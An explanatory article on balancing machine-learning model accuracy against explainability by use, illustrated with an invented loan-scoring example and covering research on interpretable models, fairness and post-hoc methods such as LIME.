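# How much explainability a learning system needs in different uses, and what it costs in learning capacity

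## Learning capacity, explainability and the proposal to balance them by use

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs that take their rules from examples. Banks use it to predict which borrowers will repay, and hospitals use it to read scans. Some of the resulting models are short enough for a person to read, but others combine so many numbers that even the engineers who built them cannot tell why they gave a particular answer. The larger models can capture more complicated patterns, so the people who build, buy or regulate these systems have to decide how much understanding to give up for predictive power. One answer is that it depends on what the system is for, an approach European ethics committees and regulators have worked on since about 2017.

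At a round table recorded in the *Compte rendu table ronde ethique et numerique les algorithmes en debat* (2025) of the CNIL, France's data-protection authority, one speaker described an algorithm as just a list of rules that a machine applies automatically. People may write the rules by hand, or a program may learn them from data. The same speaker said a main advantage of learning is speed, because a developer can reproduce a behaviour without first understanding the phenomenon behind it. Learned systems are hard to explain mostly because their developers can skip that understanding.

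### One loan, two models

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 past loans. Each record gives the borrower's income and debts, and whether the borrower repaid. The lender wants a rule for new applicants and starts with a scorecard of five lines (the figures are invented):

1. Add 1 point for every €1,000 of yearly income.
2. Subtract 1 point for every €1,000 of debt.
3. Subtract 15 points if yearly repayments come to more than a third of income.
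4. Subtract 10 points if the applicant missed a payment in the past year.
5. Lend if the total is 20 or more.

A program learns the points and the cut-off by trying different values, counting how many past loans each version would have misjudged, and keeping the version with the fewest mistakes. A clerk can then score applicants on paper. An applicant who earns €30,000, owes €14,000, repays €11,000 a year and has never missed a payment scores 30 − 14 − 15 = 1, so the lender refuses the loan. The clerk can also work out what would change the decision. With repayments of €10,000 a year and a debt of €10,000, the same applicant would score exactly 20.

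The scorecard is crude, though. It takes off 14 points for a debt of €14,000 whether the applicant draws a steady salary or earns nearly everything in the summer, and those two people may carry very different risks. To pick up such differences, the lender can split income and debts into 40 details (each month's pay, the balance on each card, the age of each loan) and let the details interact, so that the effect of one depends on the values of others. Forty details make 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. If the model gives a weight to every detail, pair and triple, it has 10,700 weights to learn, and its score for an applicant is

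score = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼₖxᵢxⱼxₖ

where the x's are the applicant's details, the w's are the weights and b is a starting value. Each step is school arithmetic. But a refusal is now the sum of thousands of small amounts, some positive and some negative, and the applicant's pay in March alone enters 781 of them. No clerk can hold that in mind. A model of this kind is a black box: people cannot follow its computation, in this case because it is too complex, in other cases because its owner keeps it secret.

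The larger model has more learning capacity, meaning the range of patterns a model can represent and learn from data. In practice people judge capacity by performance on new cases. The lender can measure this by holding back 2,000 of the 10,000 records, training both models on the other 8,000, and counting how often each is right on the held-back records. The test matters because a wider range doesn't guarantee better performance. A model with 10,700 weights and only 8,000 examples can fit those examples perfectly by memorising chance details, and then do worse than the scorecard on new applicants. Even a good result on the held-back loans applies only to people like those the lender lent to before, since it has no repayment records for anyone it turned away.

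### What it is to explain a system

Explainability is the extent to which someone can give a particular person a true and understandable account of how a system works or why it gave an output. CERNA, a former committee of French public research bodies on the ethics of digital research, used a similar idea in its 2017 report on the ethics of machine-learning research. *Quelle transparence pour les algorithmes d'apprentissage machine ?* (Pégny and Ibnouhsein, 2018) quotes the committee's definition, which says that explaining an algorithm means making its users understand what it does, with enough detail and argument to win their trust.

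CERNA's members added an example from the computer scientist Gilles Dowek. Multiplying 12,345,679 by 36 gives 444,444,444. The calculation proves the result but does not explain why every digit is a 4. An explanation would begin with the facts that 12,345,679 × 9 = 111,111,111 and 36 = 4 × 9. Similarly, anyone with a computer can reproduce the 10,700 products in the lender's larger model and confirm that they add up to a refusal, but the applicant still won't know why they were refused.

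Trust is the weak part of CERNA's definition, because people can trust an account that is false. Pégny and Ibnouhsein leave trust out of their analysis and warn that suppliers could make a product more acceptable with plausible but untrue explanations that flatter what users already believe. The word "truly" above excludes such explanations, since a faithful explanation names what actually drove the output.

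The definition also mentions a given person because an account that satisfies an engineer may be useless to a borrower. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a study by Winston Maxwell and Bruno Dumas for CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, lists four audiences: data-science teams, the people who operate a system, the people its decisions affect, and the regulators, judges and auditors who check it. The explanation each audience can use depends on their expertise, the time they have and the stakes. Maxwell and Dumas add that any simplification leaves something out, so an explanation that is easier to understand is usually less complete.

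Explainability is easily confused with several related terms, partly because authors use them differently. One is transparency, in the sense of access to code and data. Pégny and Ibnouhsein argue that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and the loan case supports them. If the lender put all 10,700 weights on its website, it would be fully transparent, but the applicant would understand the decision no better. A clerk with the scorecard, however, could give a true reason for a refusal without publishing any code. CERRE's two authors point out that the code of the learning algorithm is often public already, and that learned models are obscure because of the weights that training produced, which mean nothing to a person who reads them raw. Access is still valuable for other reasons. In the UK Statistics Authority's guidance for researchers, *Transparency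 and explainability*, openness about data and methods matters because it lets others replicate a result.

Interpretability, by contrast, depends on the form of the model. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its computation directly, as the clerk follows the scorecard. Another standard example is a small decision tree, in which the reader follows a series of if-then choices. A model's type alone does not determine whether it is interpretable. Pégny and Ibnouhsein, following the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, note that a regression (a weighted sum, like the scorecard) becomes very hard to read once it has hundreds of variables, and that a deep decision tree can be harder to understand than a compact neural network that performs a single logical operation.

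Justification concerns whether the reasons for a decision are good ones. Suppose the scorecard had a sixth line that took off 20 points for living in a certain district. The clerk could fully explain a refusal on that ground, but the applicant would have good reason to object. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that puts someone with a good credit history in the high-risk group, and the explanation gives the person's high credit score as the reason. Without the explanation, no one could see that the reason was a bad one. Even a good reason may not be a cause. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Ethical considerations in the use of Machine Learning for research and statistics*, most machine-learning models pick up correlations and do not identify causes. A true account of why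 the model refused the applicant is therefore not an account of why the applicant would have defaulted.

Explanations can also be global, covering the model's behaviour in general, or local, covering one output. The five lines of the scorecard are a global explanation, and the sum 30 − 14 − 15 = 1 is a local one. People who ask about a decision on their own case nearly always want a local explanation. In an example from Pégny and Ibnouhsein, a public office refuses someone a benefit. Telling that person that the benefit is only for couples with more than two children is useful because it is short and gives them something to contest. A lecture on social-security law would be accurate but would not help. Understanding of one kind also does not guarantee the other. For example, an engineer may know very well how a type of model works in general and be unable to account for a particular output.

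Both explanations can be read directly from the scorecard, but for the larger model somebody has to produce them, usually by running a second method on the trained model to estimate which details weighed most. This is called a post-hoc explanation. Because it comes from a separate method, it can be wrong about the model, a risk that interpretable models avoid.

### Three claims

The proposal to balance capacity and explainability by use comes down to three claims.

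1. The acceptable level of explainability depends on the use. Explanation may be slight in a game, but it is essential where a system affects people's interests, rights or safety.
2. Developers must document what they cannot explain, and the points at which a qualified person has to check, decide or take over.
3. Each sector can set thresholds, a threshold being the lowest level of explanation that a system must reach before anyone may put it to a given use.

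The first claim has the clearest history. According to Pégny and Ibnouhsein, CERNA's 2017 report recommended a compromise between intelligibility and predictive power, with the context of use determining the exact balance. They agree with this recommendation. Two years later, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI made explicability one of four ethical principles, along with respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, and fairness. Under the group's guidelines, reproduced in French in Fort's *Éthique et données* (2023), the need for explicability depends heavily on the context and on how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

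The origin of the contrast with games is harder to trace. Pégny and Ibnouhsein give chess as a case where people will be quite happy with a powerful predictor they do not understand, but they credit CERNA only with the compromise, not with this example. In the same year, *When Computers Decide* (Larus, Hankin and colleagues, 2018), a set of European recommendations on automated decisions, also contrasted game-playing with more serious decisions. Claude Kirchner, one of its co-authors, had been president of CERNA, according to the CCNE, France's national ethics committee. A common origin is therefore plausible, but this overlap does not establish one.

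"Use" in the first claim is narrower than a sector, since a single bank may have one system that refuses loans and another that sorts alerts. Telecom Paris' *The ACPR's guidelines on explainability* describes a neural network that sorts alerts. When a payment message may involve someone on a sanctions list, the network sends the alert to the appropriate level of human review. The ACPR, France's supervisor of banks and insurers, treated this black box as acceptable because it makes no sensitive decision itself.

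Severity of error, the expert group's test, does not quite cover everything the first claim includes. A refused loan of €500 does little damage, yet the applicant may still have a right to know the reason. The expert group dealt with that under fairness, on the grounds that people must be able to contest a decision, so the process behind it should be open to explanation. Severity and fairness are therefore separate grounds for demanding an explanation, and they can give different answers about the same system. Telecom Paris' *1st report of the Operational AI Ethics initiative* holds that an explanation is socially useful when its total benefits exceed its costs. That test suits explanations meant to prevent errors better than explanations a person has a right to, since a right should not usually be withheld because honouring it is expensive.

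Some people want stricter limits than a case-by-case balance would set. Ryan and Stahl's *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users*, which draws on 91 sets of guidelines, includes a 2017 recommendation by the AI Now Institute, a research group, to reconsider any use of black boxes in domains such as health care, criminal justice and welfare. Pégny and Ibnouhsein, who worry little about explainability in chess, still expect it to remain the legal default for every program, so even programs that need little explainability would face some requirement.

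The second claim also goes back in part to CERNA. Ryan and Stahl cite the 2018 English version of its report as a source for the duty to clearly identify any tension between performance and explainability. The expert group also asked for documented reasons when its principles conflict, and for more testing and stronger governance the less control people have over a system. In the loan case, the developer, who builds the model, might record that the 10,000 past loans included few self-employed borrowers and that nobody can tell how the model weighs irregular income. The deployer, who uses the model on real applicants, would then need a loan officer to decide those applications. This expert intervention works only if the developer's note reaches the deployer and the officer has the time and authority to override the model's output.

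Without the third claim, the other two leave much to the developer's judgement. Fort quotes the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff, who says that ethics codes carry no consequences for those who depart from them and that, in experiments, reading them had no significant influence on developers' decisions. A threshold gives a supervisor something to check. Setting one assumes that explainability comes in degrees and that someone can define the levels. The UK Statistics Authority calls explainability a sliding scale, and the ACPR (2020) defined four levels for finance that vary with the audience and the risk. *Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) proposes choosing the level according to the context and the cost.

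CERNA uses the word "compromise", which assumes that a lender who insists on the scorecard gives up some accuracy. Garouani and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether this is usually true. Where the scorecard is at least as accurate as the black box, the lender has nothing to balance and no good reason to prefer the black box for any use.

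## Does an interpretable model perform worse?

An interpretable model sometimes performs worse. On tables of records such as loan files, a well-chosen interpretable model often comes within a few points of the best black-box model, but on some data it falls ten or twenty points behind. The size of the gap depends mostly on the data and on how broadly one defines "interpretable".

### The price of interpretability

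Researchers have not agreed on an exact definition of interpretability, but the performance gap can be measured without one. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) assume only that somebody can sort the available models into interpretable ones and the rest. A lender might accept scorecards of up to five lines, for example, or decision trees up to three levels deep. Requiring interpretability then means choosing from a smaller set of models.

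Call the set of all available models H and the interpretable ones among them Hᵢ. A model's risk, R, is the probability that it is wrong about a new applicant. The price of interpretability is

price = R(best model in Hᵢ) − R(best model in H)

Every interpretable model also belongs to H, so the best interpretable model cannot outperform the best model in H, but it can perform equally well. In *Disciplining Deliberation*, the philosopher Fazelpour (2024) describes the accurate models and the interpretable ones as two sets that may overlap. Interpretability reduces accuracy only if no model belongs to both.

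In practice the lender never has the best model of either kind, because it has to choose on the evidence of a limited number of past loans. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore split a trained model's risk into two parts. Approximation error is the risk of the best model in the set. Estimation error is the extra risk that comes from having picked a different one. The gap that the lender observes is

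observed gap = price + (estimation error of the interpretable model − estimation error of the black box)

The part in brackets is often negative, because a larger set of models offers more ways to fit chance patterns. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the best possible scorecard misclassifies 13% of applicants and the best possible larger model 11%, a gap of 2 points. After training on 8,000 loans, the scorecard misclassifies 13.3%. The larger model has 10,700 weights to set from the same loans and misclassifies 14%, 3 points more than its best. The scorecard's error rate is 0.7 points lower, even though the gap between the best possible models is still 2 points. With several million loans, both models would come close to their best, and the larger one's error rate would be nearly 2 points lower.

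Statistical theory gives a rough idea of how much data this takes. With m training examples, the estimation error is, with high probability, at most of the order of √(d/m), where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the models in a set can label in every possible way. Quadrupling the number of loans halves this limit. Once m is far larger than d for the bigger set, the only difference left is the gap in error between the best interpretable model and the best model in the bigger set. The formula gives an upper limit, so a large model can do much better than it suggests. Dziugaite and colleagues also describe a case that favours the black box. If the bigger set contains a model with almost no error, the set's estimation error can shrink faster, in proportion to d/m.

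Requiring an interpretable model can also increase the computing time needed for learning. One example is a rule of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of yes-or-no conditions that must all hold. A person can read such a rule, but no fast algorithm can reliably learn one in that form unless two classes of computing problems, RP and NP, turn out to be the same. An algorithm can learn quickly if it is allowed to return a much longer formula instead. The long formula can make exactly the same predictions as the short one, so requiring the readable form increases the lender's computing time without reducing accuracy.

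This definition of the performance loss has limits. It treats interpretability as a yes-or-no property that is the same for every reader, and it requires the lender to decide what counts as interpretable before looking at the training data. Any measured loss also depends on what the researchers agreed to call interpretable. A lender that accepts 200-line scorecards will find a smaller loss than one that stops at five lines.

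### One percentage point for 10,000 applicants

In another invented case, a lender has 10,000 applicants. Its black box classifies 88% of them correctly and its scorecard 87%. The black box makes 1,200 mistakes and the scorecard 1,300, so the difference of one percentage point is 100 applicants.

The cost of those 100 mistakes depends on which kind they are. If the lender loses €500 in interest when it refuses someone who would have repaid, and €4,000 when a borrower defaults, the mistakes cost it between €50,000 and €400,000. Refusing a good borrower costs the lender less than a default, but the borrower may go without the car they need to get to work.

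The 100 is also a net figure. The two models might disagree about 500 applicants, with the black box right about 300 of them and the scorecard right about 200. Switching to the black box would then correct 300 decisions but make 200 others wrong, and nobody could readily explain those new errors to the applicants affected.

A gap this small is hard to detect. If the lender tests both models on 2,000 held-back loans, at the same rates they will disagree on 100, with the black box right on 60 and the scorecard right on 40. If the models were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time, so the lender would need a larger test to be confident that the gap is real. The lender might also close the gap by having a loan officer review the scorecard's reasons. The officer would need to catch only one in thirteen of the scorecard's mistakes, without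 adding new ones, to match the black box's accuracy.

### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's reply

The statistician Leo Breiman gave the best-known statement of the conflict between accuracy and interpretability in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). He wrote that accuracy generally requires more complex methods than simple, interpretable functions. Breiman had helped to develop decision trees and then random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. He rated single trees very highly for interpretability and forests very poorly, but the forests predicted better. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand the model.

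Breiman described a general tendency, but others later presented it as a law. DARPA, the US defence research agency, illustrated a call for research on explainable AI with a chart in which accuracy falls smoothly as explainability rises. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) objects that the chart is not based on data and has no units on its axes. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as age, income or number of past offences. She argues that when the analyst prepares such data well, neural networks and forests often do no better than short rule lists or logistic regression, a weighted sum much like the scorecard.

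Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. She compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with three rules that a learning algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The rules and COMPAS have similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions.

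This comparison is weaker evidence about complexity than it seems. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and that its documentation suggests people could read the model if the company published it. The comparison therefore shows that secrecy and 130 factors did not improve accuracy, but not that a complex learned model would also have failed to improve it. For that, she relies on other studies, in which standard and interpretable learning methods predicted re-arrest about equally well.

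Long models are also more vulnerable to data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers on a form with 130 questions, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Three rules that need only age, sex and prior offences give clerks far fewer chances to make a mistake, but a test on clean data would not reveal this difference.

Rudin also argues that readability can raise accuracy. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Because the team could interpret the results, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. Benchmarks keep the data fixed, so they don't measure such gains. But this is one project, reported by a member of the team, and we can't infer from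 it how often other developers would gain as much.

She does not claim that interpretable models come cheaply. They take expertise and computing time, and the developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up for brevity. CORELS makes that decision explicit. It looks for the rule list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If the developer sets λ at 0.01, a rule earns its place only by removing at least one percentage point of error.

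Companies that sell secret models have little reason to make this effort, so Rudin suggests two regulations. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The report would give regulators at least an estimate of how much accuracy an interpretable model would lose on that task.

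### Many equally good models

Rudin claims that a simple model often does as well as a complicated one. Part of the explanation goes back to Breiman, who noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and colleagues, defines the Rashomon set as all the models whose training error is below a chosen threshold, such as a small amount ε above the error of the best model. If this set is large, there is a good chance that it contains at least one simple model.

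Nobody can list every model in such a set, but comparing several learning methods is a quick way to guess whether it is large. According to *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), when many methods perform similarly on a dataset without overfitting, the reason may be a large Rashomon set. In the paper's experiments, accurate interpretable models existed in such cases. A lender could therefore train several standard models first and start the harder search for a good scorecard if they all perform about the same.

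Noise helps explain why Rashomon sets are often large for lending, health care and criminal justice. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on later illness, divorce or job loss, which the application form does not record. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, study the Rashomon ratio, the share of all models under consideration that fall within the Rashomon set. They show that noisier data lead to larger ratios because practitioners respond to noise by moving to simpler families of models. Complicated models do badly on new cases when the data are noisy, and a larger share of the models in a simpler family is nearly as good as the best.

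The argument makes several assumptions that can fail. A large set might contain only near-copies of one complicated model, so the argument works only if simple models are spread widely enough among the others that a large set probably includes one. "Equally good" also means equal to within ε. If ε is one percentage point, the set can include a scorecard that makes 100 more mistakes per 10,000 applicants, which is the kind of loss people argue about. Because the definition uses training data, the lender still has to check the chosen model on new cases.

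Two equally accurate models can give the same applicant different results. If each is wrong about 12% of people, they can disagree about as many as 24%. Semenova and colleagues measure this kind of disagreement within the Rashomon set and give reasons why it tends to grow with noise. So the noise that makes room for a simple model also tends to make an applicant's result depend more on which of the good models the lender happened to choose.

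### Tests on tables of data

*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compared simple models (logistic regression and decision trees) with black boxes (a random forest, a neural network and XGBoost) on seven public datasets. XGBoost adds up many small trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. The scores below are macro F1, which runs here from 0 to 100 and gives rare outcomes the same weight as common ones.

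| Dataset | Records | Better simple model | Best black box | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 1,000 | 70.1 | 71.6 | 1.5 |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | 93.2 | 97.4 | 4.2 |
| Spam | 4,601 | 92.1 | 95.7 | 3.6 |
| Gestures | 9,873 | 44.8 | 63.8 | 19.0 |
| Customers leaving | 10,000 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 1.6 |
| Income | 48,842 | 78.7 | 81.5 | 2.8 |
| Forest type | 581,012 | 84.4 | 94.2 | 9.8 |

The pattern fits the theory fairly well. The gaps are smallest for credit risk and customer departures, which depend a good deal on events outside the records. The measurements contain more information about gestures and forest types, and complicated models can use it. On the 1,000 credit records, the random forest scored 65.7, 4.4 points below logistic regression. Estimation error can produce a negative gap like this. However, seven datasets are too few to establish a rule. Also, a decision tree that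 does well on half a million records may be too big for anyone to read.

Elhadri and colleagues also built a neural network whose last step is a weighted sum of features. They could describe most of these features with short rules, but not always all of them. The network scored 70.0 on credit risk and 63.4 on gestures, close to the best black boxes. But an average credit decision involved 19 active features, and an average forest decision involved 115. Whether this network closes the gap depends on whether a borrower or clerk can follow a list of 19 rules.

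The choice of interpretable method also matters. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen methods on 216 real datasets, nine on 137 tasks that involved predicting a number and seven on 79 that involved predicting one of two classes. They counted a method twice if it does both. They tuned each method separately for each dataset, split the data four ways, and limited decision trees to six levels to keep them readable.

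Explainable boosting machines performed best at predicting numbers. They learn a separate curve for each feature, and sometimes for a few pairs of features, and add up the results, so a lender could print the curve that shows how the score changes with debt. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was close behind, and plain linear models were near the bottom. The boosting machines had a slight lead at predicting classes, which is the lender's task, and naive Bayes, an old method, did badly. The other methods' results overlapped so much that Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking, and no property of the datasets predicted which method would win.

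All sixteen methods are interpretable, so the study does not measure how much performance is lost by requiring interpretability. It does show how a comparison can exaggerate that loss. A researcher who uses linear regression to represent all interpretable models will often find a larger loss than one who uses an interpretable boosting machine. The study also found that a method that searches for the best small decision tree took about a hundred times as long as the ordinary method, and produced smaller trees with slightly lower accuracy.

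In all these tests, models count as interpretable because of their form. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell and colleagues (2022) instead tested how well people understood models in two public-policy settings, using tasks such as anticipating a model's output or picking out its most important feature. Participants understood black boxes about as well as the supposedly interpretable models, and the researchers found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. If that held generally, a lender that gave up a point of accuracy to use a scorecard might end up with a model that people understand no better.

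The philosophers Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, advise caution about such experiments because the participants are usually students or online workers who have no real stake in the answer and have never used the model before. A loan officer who works with the same scorecard every day may come to understand it much better. Still, the experiments are a good reason to test whether people understand a model before accepting worse performance for the sake of simplicity. Whether they understand it depends as much on its features as on its form. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, give the example of a loan refused because the applicant's "character" was too low. The rule is short, but it explains nothing to an applicant who does not know what "character" measures.

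### What foundation models for tables change

Until recently the usual black box for tabular data was a set of boosted trees, such as XGBoost or CatBoost, which the developer trained from scratch on each dataset. A tabular foundation model is instead one large neural network trained in advance on a great many tables, often artificial ones. A lender can give the network its past loans along with a new application, and the network predicts the result without further training.

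*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compares such a model, TabICLv2, with older methods on four collections of datasets. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Collection (datasets) | Logistic regression | Explainable boosting machine | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69) | 76.4 | 84.0 | 84.9 | 87.2 |
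| TabArena-Lite (38) | 80.6 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| TALENT (181) | 73.8 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 83.0 |
| BeyondArena (98) | 78.0 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 83.9 |

The boosting machine scores at most 2 points below CatBoost, and slightly above it on one collection, which supports what Rudin wrote in 2018. It scores 1.4 to 5.1 points below TabICLv2, and logistic regression scores 5.9 to 10.8 points below TabICLv2. The gap is larger because the best available black box has improved, so a claim that interpretable models perform as well as black boxes can become outdated.

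Estimation error is a likely explanation. Eisenberg and colleagues gave each model at most 1,600 training rows, and simple models used to have an advantage on such small tables because they had less to learn. A foundation model has already been trained to favour the kinds of pattern found in tables, so it can stay flexible with less risk of overfitting a small sample.

The same networks can also support more readable predictions. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the last step of an earlier model, TabICL, with a weighted average of past results:

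prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Each y is 1 if that past borrower repaid and 0 if not. Each weight w increases with the similarity the network computes between that borrower and the applicant, and the weights add up to 1. A loan officer could look up the past cases that had the largest weights. On 55 datasets, the best version was right 82.88% of the time, compared with 83.05% for the original model and 83.33% for a combination of several runs of the original. The difference between the best version and a single run of the original was not statistically significant.

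That version is hard to use as an explanation, though. Its weights were spread about as widely as if it had relied equally on 29% of the training records, which for a lender with 8,000 past loans would be about 2,300 cases per decision. When Miftachov and colleagues limited the model to the five most similar cases, few enough for a loan officer to read, accuracy fell to 81.28%, 1.8 points below the original. In every version, a neural network decides which cases are similar, and nobody can follow how.

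Eisenberg and colleagues retested the method with a Gaussian measure of similarity and found that it trailed TabICLv2 by 0.5 to 4.6 points, depending on the collection. Part of that gap probably exists because TabICLv2 is stronger than the older model the method builds on. Their own method fits a weighted sum to each new case by combining a general formula with a correction learned from up to 400 similar records. It trails TabICLv2 by only 0.3 to 1.6 points, and the features' contributions add up exactly to the score.

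Here too, part of the process stays hidden, because the contributions do not show how a feature influenced the choice of similar records. An applicant's pay in March could have zero weight in the final sum and still have determined which past borrowers the model compared them with. In that case, an officer who told the applicant that their March pay played no part would be wrong. These hybrids make the last step of a prediction readable with little loss of performance, but a lender that has to give reasons for a refusal would need to know whether explaining that step is enough.

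### Simplicity and equity

The losses discussed so far have been in accuracy averaged over everybody. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that simplifying a model can also harm a disadvantaged group in particular. In their mathematical framework, a simple model treats people the same even when they differ in ways that matter, and for any such model there is a more complex one that is both more efficient and more equitable.

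For example, suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants and enough money for 500 loans. Half of the applicants live in a poorer district.

| Income | Missed a payment before | Applicants | From the poorer district | Share who will repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | No | 250 | 50 | 90% |
| Higher | Yes | 250 | 50 | 70% |
| Lower | No | 200 | 140 | 85% |
| Lower | Yes | 300 | 260 | 50% |

If the lender looks only at income, it lends to the 500 higher earners. Of these, 400 repay, and 100 of the loans go to the poorer district. If it also looks at missed payments, it lends to the 450 people who have never missed one and allocates the other 50 loans by lottery among higher earners who have missed payments. In that case 430 people repay, and about 200 loans go to the poorer district. The simpler rule is worse for both the lender and the district because it excludes reliable people on low incomes.

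The simple rule also gives the lender a reason to discriminate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan write that simplicity "transforms disadvantage into bias". Within each row of the table, people repay at the same rate wherever they live, so an address doesn't help a lender that sees both features predict repayment. But among lower earners as a whole, 71% of those from elsewhere will repay and only 62% of those from the poorer district. A lender that ignores missed payments could predict better by counting an address in the poorer district against an applicant.

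The result is an argument against oversimplifying, but not necessarily for black boxes, since the better rule in the example has two features and anyone can read it. Like the performance lost by requiring interpretability, the theorem concerns what the models could do in principle, so a complex model trained on a few thousand loans may not find the fairer pattern. A lender can still check who bears the extra mistakes before accepting a simpler model for its average accuracy.

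### Whether a well-specified use removes the conflict

Grote and Buchholz argue that much of the conflict between accuracy and interpretability disappears once people specify exactly what a model is for. They say they know of no proof that the two must conflict. This is compatible with the formula for the performance lost by requiring interpretability, which shows only that the loss cannot be negative. On their account, a real trade-off exists only if one cannot have both and choosing between them is hard.

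The first condition fails where an interpretable model is as accurate as any other, as in Rudin's example of predicting re-arrest. Grote and Buchholz accept her claim for structured data but point out that machine learning brings the greatest benefits in other areas, such as images, where individual features mean little. The second condition fails where one quality clearly matters more than the other. Grote and Buchholz cite AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Researchers treat its predictions as hypotheses and test them by experiment, so for now it makes sense to choose the most accurate model even if nobody understands it.

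They conclude that people can settle such cases on grounds of knowledge alone, without moral judgements. That is convincing for AlphaFold, but less so for a lender whose best scorecard really is two points less accurate. To specify the use, the lender would have to state whether the purpose is only to predict repayment or also to let applicants contest a refusal. That decision depends on what the lender owes applicants, so describing the use already requires a moral judgement. This supports the proposal to tie explainability to the use, but it doesn't make the hard cases easier.

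Fazelpour instead questions whether a less accurate model gives worse results in practice, since a model can accurately predict the wrong thing. He cites a health-care system that used patients' past spending as a proxy for their medical needs. Spending was an especially poor guide to the needs of Black patients, so predicting it more accurately would not have meant better care. A lender has a similar problem if its records show who repaid but not who had to skip meals to do it.

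Fazelpour also points out that models often advise people who make the final decision, so the accuracy that matters is that of the person and the model together. An officer who understands a scorecard may notice that it doesn't account for an applicant's new job, and may correct for that. With a black box, the same officer might defer to the output or ignore it altogether. An updated model may also be more accurate overall but fail on cases where staff had learned to rely on the old version. Fazelpour concludes that giving up some accuracy in the model can improve the decisions.

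An interpretable model can perform worse, but Grote and Buchholz doubt that there is enough evidence yet to say whether it does. In one experiment they describe, participants could follow a simple model's predictions more easily but made no better decisions and failed to correct its mistakes. In another, people with interpretable models became overconfident even when the output was obviously wrong. A lender can test this by giving some officers an interpretable scorecard and others a black-box model, having both groups assess the same past applications, and counting the mistakes in their final decisions.

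## Can a complex model be explained after training?

A lender whose black box is more accurate than its scorecard would not have to give up that accuracy if it could explain each of the black box's decisions afterwards. Whether it can depends on the kind of explanation. Some post-hoc explanations are exact answers to narrow questions, while others are estimates that can be wrong about the model.

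### Three ways to explain one refusal

Suppose a lender uses a model to predict the risk that a borrower will default, and refuses anyone above 20%. To keep the arithmetic short, the model in this example uses only two details about each borrower.

| | Steady income | Seasonal income |
|---|---|---|
| Light debt | 4% | 4% |
| Heavy debt | 12% | 40% |

The model's four predictions are easy to read directly, so we can check what each explanation method reports against them. The model predicts a 40% risk for an applicant with heavy debt and a seasonal income, and the lender refuses the loan. Seasonal income adds 28 percentage points to the predicted risk for someone with heavy debt, but nothing for someone with light debt.

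LIME, a method from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model that imitates the black box around a single case. This stand-in is called a local surrogate. The method has five steps:

1. Create variants of the applicant by changing some of the details.
2. Run the black box on every variant and record its predictions.
3. Give each variant a weight, which is smaller the less it resembles the applicant.
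4. Fit a short weighted sum to the predictions, so that errors on the closest variants count most.
5. Present the numbers in that sum as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, z is a variant, π(z) is its weight and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of features.

The example has only four possible variants. If the applicant's own record has weight 1, a record with one change 0.5 and a record with two changes 0.25, the best fit is

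risk = −8.4 + 26.7 (if debt is heavy) + 18.7 (if income is seasonal)

This correctly ranks debt above income for this applicant, but it puts the applicant's risk at 36.9% when the model predicts 40%, and it gives someone with neither problem an impossible risk of −8.4%. The numbers also depend on the weights. If the weights for one and two changes are 0.1 and 0.01, debt counts for 33.5 points and income for 25.5. The person running LIME must choose the neighbourhood's width, and no width is correct in general.

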